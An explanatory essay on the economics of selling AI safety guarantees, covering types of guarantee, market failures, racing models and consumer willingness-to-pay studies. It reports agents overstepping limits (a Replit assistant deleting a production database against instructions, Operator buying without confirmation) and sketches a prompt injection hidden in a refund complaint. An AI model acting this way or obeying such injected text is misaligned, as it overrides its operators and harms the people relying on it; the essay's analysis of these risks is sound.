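# Can AI safety guarantees be sold? Commercial incentives for controllable AI

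## What is a safety guarantee for an AI system, and who could buy one?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a checkable commitment about what the system will not do. The commitment must be backed by something, such as a mathematical proof, test results, a certificate from an outside organisation or a promise to pay when things go wrong. Safety guarantees became a commercial subject when AI agents arrived. These systems take instructions in ordinary language, form a plan and act on it with little or no human oversight. An agent that moves money or edits records can do damage that a program for drafting letters mostly cannot. Some developers and startups therefore believe that customers will pay for AI that reliably does what they tell it and nothing else, and that these sales could fund a good deal of safety research.

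Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer complains about a duplicate fee, the agent looks up the account, decides whether the complaint is valid and, if it is, sends the money. The bank allows at most $500 per refund and wants a guarantee that the agent will never pay more. The bank probably wants several things from this guarantee (control, reliability, security and alignment), and a seller can deliver any one of them without the rest.

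Controllability is the degree to which a system does what its operator instructs, stays within set limits and lets people correct or stop it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as the property that lets an authorised human or another external agent intervene in the system's functioning. The system must show this controller its state, and accept and execute the controller's instructions. For the bank, this means that staff can see a pending refund of $4,000 and that the stop button works. This is a fairly weak requirement, because an agent that repeatedly tries to overpay still counts as controllable if somebody can see the attempt and halt it. The bank wants the limit to hold even when nobody is watching, which requires controllability in the broader sense. Agents have broken limits of this kind in practice. *Towards a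 Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Reliability is how often a system performs a task correctly under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adds a time interval to the definition, so a reliable agent must get refunds right next month as well as this week. Rabanser and colleagues tested a case close to the bank's, running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 through 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules far less often than the old ones. Part of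 the scoring measures an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. An agent that gets the same refund wrong every time scores a perfect 1, so consistency is only part of what a buyer means by reliable.

The word "never" in the bank's request is also a problem because an average hides rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as an agent that commits a trivial one (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure for this sort of reason, and recommend treating any decline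 in it as a hard constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that, for agents generally, most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

Neither property covers security, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks. A customer might hide a line in a complaint instructing the agent to ignore its refund policy. Rabanser and colleagues do not test for such attacks, so the bank could not use even an excellent score on their tests to judge whether the agent would resist a fraudster.

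Finally, alignment concerns whether a system's goals match what people want. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a consistent and robust agent can still pursue goals that depart from the user's intent. An agent trained to please customers, for example, might keep every refund under $500 but approve thousands of claims it should reject. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), safety is a property of the whole system, and even a well-aligned model can cause harm through its tools, its memory or the loop of steps it runs in. It also matters whose wishes the agent follows, since a perfectly controllable agent would obey a bank that told it to refuse refunds its customers are owed.

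### The forms a guarantee can take

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system has a specified property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements for such a proof: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to that model. Unlike testing, which covers a sample of inputs, a proof covers every possible input. The buyer doesn't have to trust the seller either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check even a proof too long for anyone to read.

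For a refund limit, it makes sense to leave the AI out of the proof. The bank can add a gate to its payment software that rejects any refund above $500, and prove that the gate works. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, noting that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system when they cannot define it for the AI inside. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, also accepts guarantees that cover only some modules. The limit is then certain to hold as long as the hardware, the ledger and the definition of "a refund" match the proof's assumptions. Forty refunds of $490 to the same person would still be within the limit. If a proved property fails in use, one of those assumptions was false, and the proof alone gives the bank no claim against anyone. It is much harder to say whether formal verification, the computer-checked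 kind of proof, can extend beyond gates to the agent's own behaviour.

The next kind of guarantee is a statistical bound from testing, in which the seller promises a maximum failure rate. If the agent's true rate of over-limit payments is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after 30,000 clean test refunds, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the agent overpays less than once in 10,000 refunds. At a million refunds a year, that still allows up to a hundred overpayments. Dalrymple and colleagues apply a looser version of this reasoning to self-driving cars, suggesting that a million miles without an intervention indicates a failure rate below one per million miles. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate has about a 37% chance of a clean million. They also note the main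 weakness of such a bound, that it holds only while conditions resemble the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and a bank's customers may learn which wording gets a refund.

Anyone with access to the system can rerun the tests, though in practice the developer or a hired tester does it. Failure is hard to establish because one overpayment doesn't refute a claim about an error rate. The bank has to count mistakes for some time before it can say that the seller was wrong.

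An independent certificate is a promise from an outside body that the system met a published list of requirements on the date of the audit. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent that had earned one such certificate, AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The agent was put through simulated attacks to estimate how often and how badly it failed, and insurers used the results to cover the remaining risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the launch as an early sign of where the market is heading. Without the insurance, a company whose certified system failed might lose its certificate, but the customer would still bear the loss.

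A contractual promise to pay fixes only what happens to the money after the agent acts, and commits the seller or a backer to nothing about the agent's behaviour. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Trust* that such promises fill what they call a guarantee gap between technical methods, which make failure less likely, and the enforceable protection that users with a lot at stake need. Hua told Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, that "probability is not a guarantee". The standard proposed in *Quantifying Trust* sorts jobs by what the customer puts at risk. When an agent writes a report, the customer risks only the fee, so it is enough for a third party to hold the fee in escrow until the work passes inspection. An agent that issues refunds for a bank spends the bank's money before anyone can verify the decision, so the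 agent's provider posts collateral and an underwriter charges a premium and agrees to reimburse the bank if an evaluator or arbiter decides that a failure meets the conditions in the contract.

Hua and colleagues have so far tried the scheme only in simulation, and some of them work for t54.ai, the startup behind it. The more basic limit is that compensation suits losses that somebody can price. They restrict their model to monetary assets for clarity, and it is not obvious how an underwriter would write the conditions for a leaked medical history.

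The weakest form of guarantee is the developer's own assurance, such as a policy document, a published test report or a reputation. The developer does the checking, and if the assurance fails, the customer's main remedy is to switch to another supplier. This kind of assurance still seems to sell. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said its safety-first positioning reassures corporate buyers that its models carry less risk than competitors'. But a developer can revise its assurances. When Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

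This ranking orders guarantees by how much the buyer learns from them about what the system will do, but a buyer may reasonably prefer another order. For example, a bank with a thousand small overpayments a year might well prefer coverage from a solvent insurer to a mathematical proof about the system's behavior.

### Who bears the harm, and who might pay

Consumers suffer some of the worst outcomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents growing more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. (Trout, the lead author, works for the company that issues the AIUC-1 certificate.) A chatbot subscriber can switch to a different chatbot, but the bank's customers can't choose which agent reads their complaints. They bear the harm when it wrongly refuses a refund, even though they were never potential buyers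 of a guarantee.

Businesses that deploy AI are the most obvious buyers. They face direct losses, such as the overpaid refunds, and liability to others. Call Centre Helper's *What High-Profile AI Blunders Can Teach Us* recounts how Air Canada refused to honour a refund policy its chatbot had made up, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Businesses also lose the benefit of AI on work they never hand over to it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

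AI developers face lawsuits and lose contracts when their products fail. Many also build on another company's model and inherit defects they can neither see nor fix. Insurers are exposed too, though some have hardly noticed. Their existing policies for cyber incidents and professional liability often cover AI losses without naming them, so nobody has priced the risk. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could lead many policyholders to file claims at once. Insurers therefore have good reason to want evidence about other companies' refund agents, even if they have little use for one themselves.

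Governments are partly ordinary customers. New York City's chatbot for businesses, another case listed by Rabanser and colleagues, gave them illegal advice. Governments also help cover losses that grow too large for private companies to absorb. Trout and colleagues expect that public backstops may have to be part of the cover for extreme cases, including biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

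Some sellers offer these buyers a safer model, and others offer a safety tool for other companies' models. Anthropic is the first kind of seller, and Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credits its focus on safety with helping it to win over big business. The bank could buy its agent from such a developer, or it could keep its current agent and buy a separate monitor that inspects each payment. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, published a list of such tools arranged by customer: tools for examining a model's internals for companies that train models, misuse monitoring for those that build applications on them, run-time guardrails for enterprises that use them, and audits and safety-linked insurance to reward safer models across the market. Toolmakers can serve users of every model but usually cannot change the model itself. Developers can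 do that through training, but their safety work reaches only their own customers.

The BlueDot Impact essay urges people to found safety companies but concedes that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety". These two points correspond to the two theses about where safety guarantees lead.

The optimistic thesis is that the market will fund research into controllable AI because customers want control. On this view, a bank will not let an AI agent manage its accounts until it can put a bound on what might go wrong. The developer that offers this bound wins the contract and uses the revenue to fund research into better ones. The London startup Conjecture built its business on a version of this idea.

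The sceptical thesis is that customers pay only for safety that protects them. On this view, the bank will pay to prevent a $4,000 refund and to stay out of court, but not to prevent harms to strangers or to society as a whole. Research into those harms will need other funding.

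## Why might a market supply too little safety?

The legal economist Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected reduction in harm. A market supplies too little safety when cost-justified precautions go unsold, which can happen even if every buyer and seller is rational and calculates the odds correctly.

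### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose a developer sells small online shops AI agents that handle refunds. It can add a safeguard that makes it harder for fraudsters to trick an agent into revealing shoppers' card details. The safeguard costs $10 per shop each year and cuts the yearly risk of a leak from 2% to 1%. A leak costs the shop $600 in wasted time and lost sales, and costs outsiders (the shoppers and their card companies) $9,400.

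The safeguard is worth 1% of $600, or $6, to the shop, so the shop sensibly refuses to pay $10 for it. It is worth 1% of $10,000, or $100, to everyone together, which is ten times its cost, yet nobody buys it. Economists call the outsiders' losses an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. The shoppers and card companies would gain $94 between them and could in theory pay the missing $4. But until a leak happens, the shoppers don't know that they will be the victims, or that the shop uses an AI agent.

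The shop may buy the safeguard even if it bears only part of the loss from a leak. The safeguard is worth $10 to the shop once its own share reaches $1,000 per leak, so a law that moved just $400 of the outsiders' losses onto the shop would be enough. A better safeguard that cost $90 and prevented one more leak per hundred shops would also be cost-justified, but the shop would buy it only if it bore $9,000 per leak. Partial liability therefore leads shops to buy cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

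AI systems seem likely to cause a lot of harm of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but not the system's developer. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of software that courts buy to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where the defendant suffers from the software's biases. It also mentions future generations, who cannot penalise anyone for harming them.

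### Claims that buyers cannot check

Now suppose the shop bears $2,000 of the cost of each leak. The safeguard is worth $20 to the shop and costs the developer $10, so a sale at any price in between would benefit both. But the shop can't see whether an agent contains the safeguard, and every developer claims that it does. If only 40% of them are telling the truth, the claim is worth 40% of $20, or $8. Honest developers can't cover their $10 cost at that price, so they drop the safeguard or leave the market. The share of true claims then falls, which lowers the value of the claim further.

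An honest developer can cover its costs if at least half of the claims are true. Even then, a dishonest developer collects the same price without paying for the safeguard, so lying is more profitable on any single sale.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the general argument with the example of used cars. Suppose the quality of cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. A buyer who can't judge quality has to offer one price for all of them. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to the buyer, who would lose money by paying 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no car sells. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most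 important single contribution to the economics of information when it gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize.

The problem is harder for AI than for used cars. Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, but Askell and colleagues point out that an AI company may be wrong about how safe its own system is. The threat of punishment for lying won't do much to deter an overconfident developer, who makes the same false claim as a dishonest one but believes it.

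Buyers who instead wait to see which products fail will learn slowly, even about fairly common accidents. To tell a leak rate of 1% from one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, somebody would need a year's records from about 2,300 shops for each product. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then. A more serious objection to waiting, from Askell and colleagues, is that some failures could be irreversible or catastrophic.

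### Losses larger than the company

A company can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could cause a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. A measure that cuts the probability of this catastrophe by one in 10,000 saves society $100 million in expectation, but it saves the developer only $100,000, because the developer has only $1 billion to lose. If the developer cares only about profit, it will refuse to spend $200,000 on the measure, even though the measure is worth $100 million to society.

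Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses parties like this, which cannot fully pay the damages they legally owe. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, a party with too few assets takes too little care. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the policy would cover losses it would never have paid. (Later work by Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, examines the two remedies in its title.)

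The gap depends on the company's wealth relative to the harm, so it shrinks as developers get richer. A developer worth $500 billion would save itself $50 million by taking the same measure, half of what society saves. In this respect, a giant company has better incentives than a startup with a powerful model and little money. This assumes that a court would take the full $500 billion. Askell and colleagues doubt that liability works for catastrophes at all, since the legal system has to survive the accident and keep up with the technology before it can enforce a judgment.

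Customers won't pay for the missing safety either. A $1 trillion loss spread over eight billion people comes to $125 each, so a safety measure that reduces its probability by one in 10,000 is worth a little over one cent to each person. A developer with 100 million customers could collect about $1.25 million for the measure if every customer paid exactly what it was worth to them, but each would do better by letting the others pay.

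### What competition adds

These failures can all occur even when companies are not in a hurry. Competition adds another problem, because safety takes time and computing power that a company could use to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that delay a release to run more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

Much of the formal work on this problem goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success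 at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* on average. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, so that *se*/μ = 1/*n*. The safety level *s* is then μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

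The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by abandoning all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

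These percentages are useful for showing the direction of the effects, not as forecasts. More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this model, although extra teams can lower it when ability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Information about capabilities also raises the risk compared with complete ignorance. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it depends partly on their assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes winning probabilistic, so a team with a small lead can still lose. In that model, publishing everyone's capabilities is usually safer than keeping them private, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Publishing is more dangerous only if a small lead almost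 guarantees victory.

There are no customers in either model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, leave some room for them. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance (*p*) and safety (*s*), where *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ)

*X* is the computing power used for safety, *A* and α describe how productive that computing power is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. They interpret a high θ as a large "safety tax". Suppose that both safety and performance grow with the square root of the computing power behind them. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29% when θ is 2 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5. Whether growth makes AI safer therefore depends heavily on θ, which nobody has measured well.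 θ can even be zero or negative where buyers think only safe systems perform well. They give self-driving cars as an example.

A discovery that makes safety cheaper may not reduce overall risk, according to Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model by Trager and four co-authors. Developers can use the discovery to make their current systems safer, or they can build more powerful and riskier systems and end up with the same overall risk as before. Competition pushes them towards the second choice, and in some scenarios it cancels the whole benefit. Selling safety tools to AI companies may therefore reduce risk less than hoped. The effect disappears once developers have reached the highest performance they can afford, because they can't then trade the extra safety for more performance.

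*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

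In the same model, a company that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. So a safety guarantee that rivals can check might be worth offering even if no buyer would pay for it.

It is hard for AI companies to check whether their rivals have stopped advancing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good, while the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits rises. If another month of work would raise a company's future profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues. When each company sees immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk matches the profit growth. When they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes a possible outcome, and it can become the only one if each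 company strongly suspects that the other is reckless. Even the outcome where both stop is not very reassuring, because the companies ignore everyone else's losses.

In January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with the models.

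Behavioural evidence is more limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race where unsafe development was faster. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the theory, although the players had much less to lose than an AI company does.

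### The case that markets reward safety

Many fiercely competitive industries still make fairly safe products. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. This counts only partly in favour of markets, since regulation and liability come from governments and courts.

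They do describe how customers can discipline a seller on their own. People who can observe a product's safety, either before buying it or from the harm it causes afterwards, will avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that expects to keep the same customers for years also has a reputation to protect. The developer who falsely claims to have the $10 safeguard saves $10 per shop by leaving it out, but causes one extra leak per hundred shops. If a shop leaves after a leak, and its future business was worth more than $1,000 in profit, the developer loses money by cheating. A small shop on a cheap subscription is probably worth less than this, but a bank is worth far more. Publicity lowers the threshold. If every leak also drives away nineteen other shops, the developer loses money by cheating when each shop is worth more than $50.

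Reputation does much less to prevent rare disasters, because a developer that skips the measure against the $1 trillion catastrophe will have the same record as a careful one 9,999 times in 10,000.

Being first may also matter less than it does in the race models. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want. They limit their argument about racing to cases where the first company has at least a moderate advantage. They treat companies as seeking only profit in order to examine a worst case, and note that technology workers have shown they care about how their products affect society.

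The strongest argument for the market is probably that safety can be part of the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations costs the agency money, so safety training lowers its costs and helps it win business from its rivals. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. In some cases they spend more than would be best for the industry and its consumers combined, though that measure leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

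The developer has weaker incentives. Its safety training benefits all its customers, but it keeps only part of the gain because it has to bargain over fees. Suppose it keeps half under a subscription, and the usefulness of its general safety data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount. It then collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, each paying separately for work the developer could have done once.

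These results apply to ordinary errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the businesses money. Results about supply chains also depend on how the economic model is set up. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak safety rule for the businesses that adapt an AI model can make the final product less safe. Tsoy's model, which adds competition and bargaining, produces no such effect.

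### When a market would supply enough

The textbook answer, which Askell and colleagues repeat, is that companies invest the right amount in safety if markets work well and everyone knows the expected harm. The shop example gives a more practical version. A shop will pay enough to cover the cost of a safeguard if

*q* × Δ*p* × *L* ≥ *c*

where *q* is the share of sellers' claims that are true, Δ*p* is the reduction in accident risk, *L* is the buyer's loss per accident and *c* is the cost of the safeguard. With *q* at 40%, Δ*p* at 1% and *L* at $2,000, the left side is $8 and a $10 safeguard goes unsold. A market would sell every cost-justified safeguard only if *L* covered the whole harm and *q* were close to 1. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, propose insurance, audits, purchasing standards and checks by investors as ways to move towards this.

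Customers aren't involved in some safety decisions, so good choices there depend on the developer's own incentives. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes a single company deciding whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. The company makes the socially best choice if the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. Suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion and benefit its customers by $3 billion. The company should then pay for a quarter of any harm. If it paid for all of the harm but received only a quarter of the benefit, it would wait too long to release the system.

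Adding a rival can upset this balance. If the first company to release wins a larger market share, both may release too early, even when liability is set correctly. Each may instead delay its release so that the other discovers the dangers at its own expense. So besides correctly set liability, the market needs modest rewards for being first and developers rich enough to pay for their share of the worst accidents.

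Overpaid refunds come close to meeting all of these conditions. The bank bears nearly the whole loss and can find it in its own ledger, the sums are small next to a large developer's assets, and a month's delay in getting the agent would do little damage. An AI system that helps a stranger build a biological weapon meets almost none of these conditions. Many other harms fall in between, and where they fall depends partly on how a company makes its money. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that the way companies commercialise AI may affect how much safety its users demand.

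## Will consumers pay for safer AI?

Chatbot subscribers usually don't know what a safeguard is worth to them, whereas an online shop can work this out if it knows roughly what a leak would cost. AI companies rarely sell safeguards separately, so there are also few market prices to study. Researchers have instead run surveys and small artificial markets, where participants will pay a few dollars a month to protect their own privacy and a little more for a tool that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people will pay for a safeguard that protects only others.

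### How to put a price on a feature

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for something, and the simplest way to measure it is to ask for a number. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults what they would pay for an AI agent to take over everyday jobs such as booking travel, and one of the answers was $200,000. People aren't used to coming up with prices themselves, so many researchers estimate the figure indirectly.

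In a choice experiment, people pick between products that differ in several features and in price. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, showed 1,999 US users of AI assistants six pairs of imaginary subscription plans each. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them and whether the answers contained sponsored content. Zou then fitted a model in which the appeal of a plan is

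*U* = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Training + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price + ε

Each β measures how much a feature raises or lowers a plan's appeal, and ε stands for everything else that affects the choice. Dividing the coefficient for human review by the coefficient for price gives the price change that would cancel out the effect of human review. In Zou's data, removing human review raised the chance that people chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by just over one point. So people would pay about $11.20 more a month to avoid human review.

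The main weakness of this method is that nobody pays real money. Three privacy features in a short list may also get more attention than they would on an ordinary sign-up page. Zou leaves out the cases where people rejected both plans, so the results describe trade-offs among those who would choose a plan. Zou also treats the dollar figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

The other common method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person bids against a random price instead of other bidders. She names the most she would pay, a computer draws a price, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Suppose a label is worth 17 cents to her. If she bids 10 and the computer draws 14, she misses a purchase that would have left her 3 cents better off. If she bids 25 and it draws 22, she pays 22 cents for something worth 17 to her. Her bid determines whether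 she buys but doesn't affect the price, so she can't do better than to bid 17.

Bidding honestly is the best strategy only if real money changes hands, and that encourages honest bids only if people understand the procedure. The sums are usually tiny, and the product often exists only in the experiment. The range of permitted bids can also affect the results, because an unsure bidder may well pick an amount near the middle.

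### Privacy

Zou's respondents valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping their conversations out of training data at $2.97. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The value of keeping conversations out of training data also rose with sensitivity, from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same.

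These sums are large given how few people have paid for privacy. More than 80% of the respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes this gap mainly to a lack of information. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know used more protective tools. This fits Akerlof's argument about claims that buyers can't check. In the experiment, everybody could take each plan's description as true, which real customers can't do.

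The feature people value most, keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, complicates the hope that consumers will fund safety in general. AI companies have staff read some conversations to catch fraudsters and other dangerous users, so a customer who pays for this privacy may slightly reduce everyone else's protection.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a privacy experiment with real money. Its 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35 coins (50 coins were worth $1). The personalised basket required sharing data with the AI, and that data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. Before a second round, participants could bid for a label that eliminated the risk of a leak.

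The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had avoided the AI should therefore have bid 15, and people who had used it anyway should have bid less, since a 30% chance of losing 30 coins costs only 9 coins on average. But the users bid 17.7 coins and the non-users bid 13.6. Even users who knew the risk was 30% bid 17.3. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for transparency and will overpay for a label that removes all uncertainty.

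This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so the optimum of 15 was also the average that random bidding would produce. The gap between users and non-users suggests that the bids weren't purely random. However, a comparison group faced a surcharge lottery instead of a leak, with the same odds and cost, and bid about as much to avoid it. The bids therefore probably reflect a dislike of uncertain losses more than a desire for privacy. Privacy did start to matter after a leak. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while people who learned that they had lost the lottery did not.

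The threat of a data leak reduced use of the AI, compared with the lottery, only when participants didn't know the exact risk. When they knew the risk was 30%, about half used the AI whether they faced a leak or the lottery. Among participants told only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, 56% used the AI when they faced the lottery, 42% when a leak would expose data about their preferences and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. People seem to have treated a leak like any other risk once they knew how likely it was. So a developer that can credibly state its failure rate might win customers even if the rate isn't very good.

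The main difficulty is making the label credible. Participants in the experiment could rely completely on the label, but Erlei and colleagues point out that Apple's privacy labels sometimes contradict what apps do. They also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a small premium for privacy.

### Accuracy and trust

Consumers pay more for a more reliable tool, though perhaps not as much as they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The middle column below gives the average value of a try if the tool kept failing at the rate they had seen.

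| Errors seen | Average winnings per try | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the value of a try falls by 20 cents and the mean bid falls by 6 cents. Some of this caution is reasonable, because ten demonstrations are a small sample and participants had to write their own prompts, so their success rate could easily have differed from the one they saw. The bids are also near the middle of the permitted range of zero to just under $0.50. Taken at face value, though, the results mean a developer who cut its error rate from 50% to 10% could recover less than a third of the improvement's value from these customers.

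People's bids depended little on which tasks went wrong. Anthis and colleagues had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to alarm people more, but the mean bid was $0.23 after those mistakes and $0.25 after mistakes on hard diagrams, a difference that could be due to chance. If consumers respond mostly to the number of errors rather than the kind, it will be hard to charge them for a guarantee against one rare and serious kind.

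Trust seems to influence whether people pay at all, but not how much. Wheeler and colleagues collected 2,601 judgements from their 289 respondents, covering nine areas of life from travel to mental health. The median answer was $10 for a one-off service and $5 a month for a subscription, and around 30% of the answers were zero. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with 52% higher odds of paying something for a subscription. From the overall average, that would raise the share of payers from about 70% to 78%. Among people who would pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount, but each extra point of expected financial savings went with a monthly payment about 15% higher.

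A survey about imaginary agents can't show that trust causes anyone to pay. But if the pattern is real, a safety guarantee would help a company win customers without letting it charge each of them much more. That could still be profitable, especially for a product that costs little to supply to each extra customer.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who were open to some automation how they would like the agent to work, which is about as close as these studies get to measuring demand for controllability. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override the agent's actions. One respondent wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Nobody had prompted respondents to think about control, so the true demand is probably higher. But control doesn't seem to be the first thing consumers think of when they imagine an AI agent.

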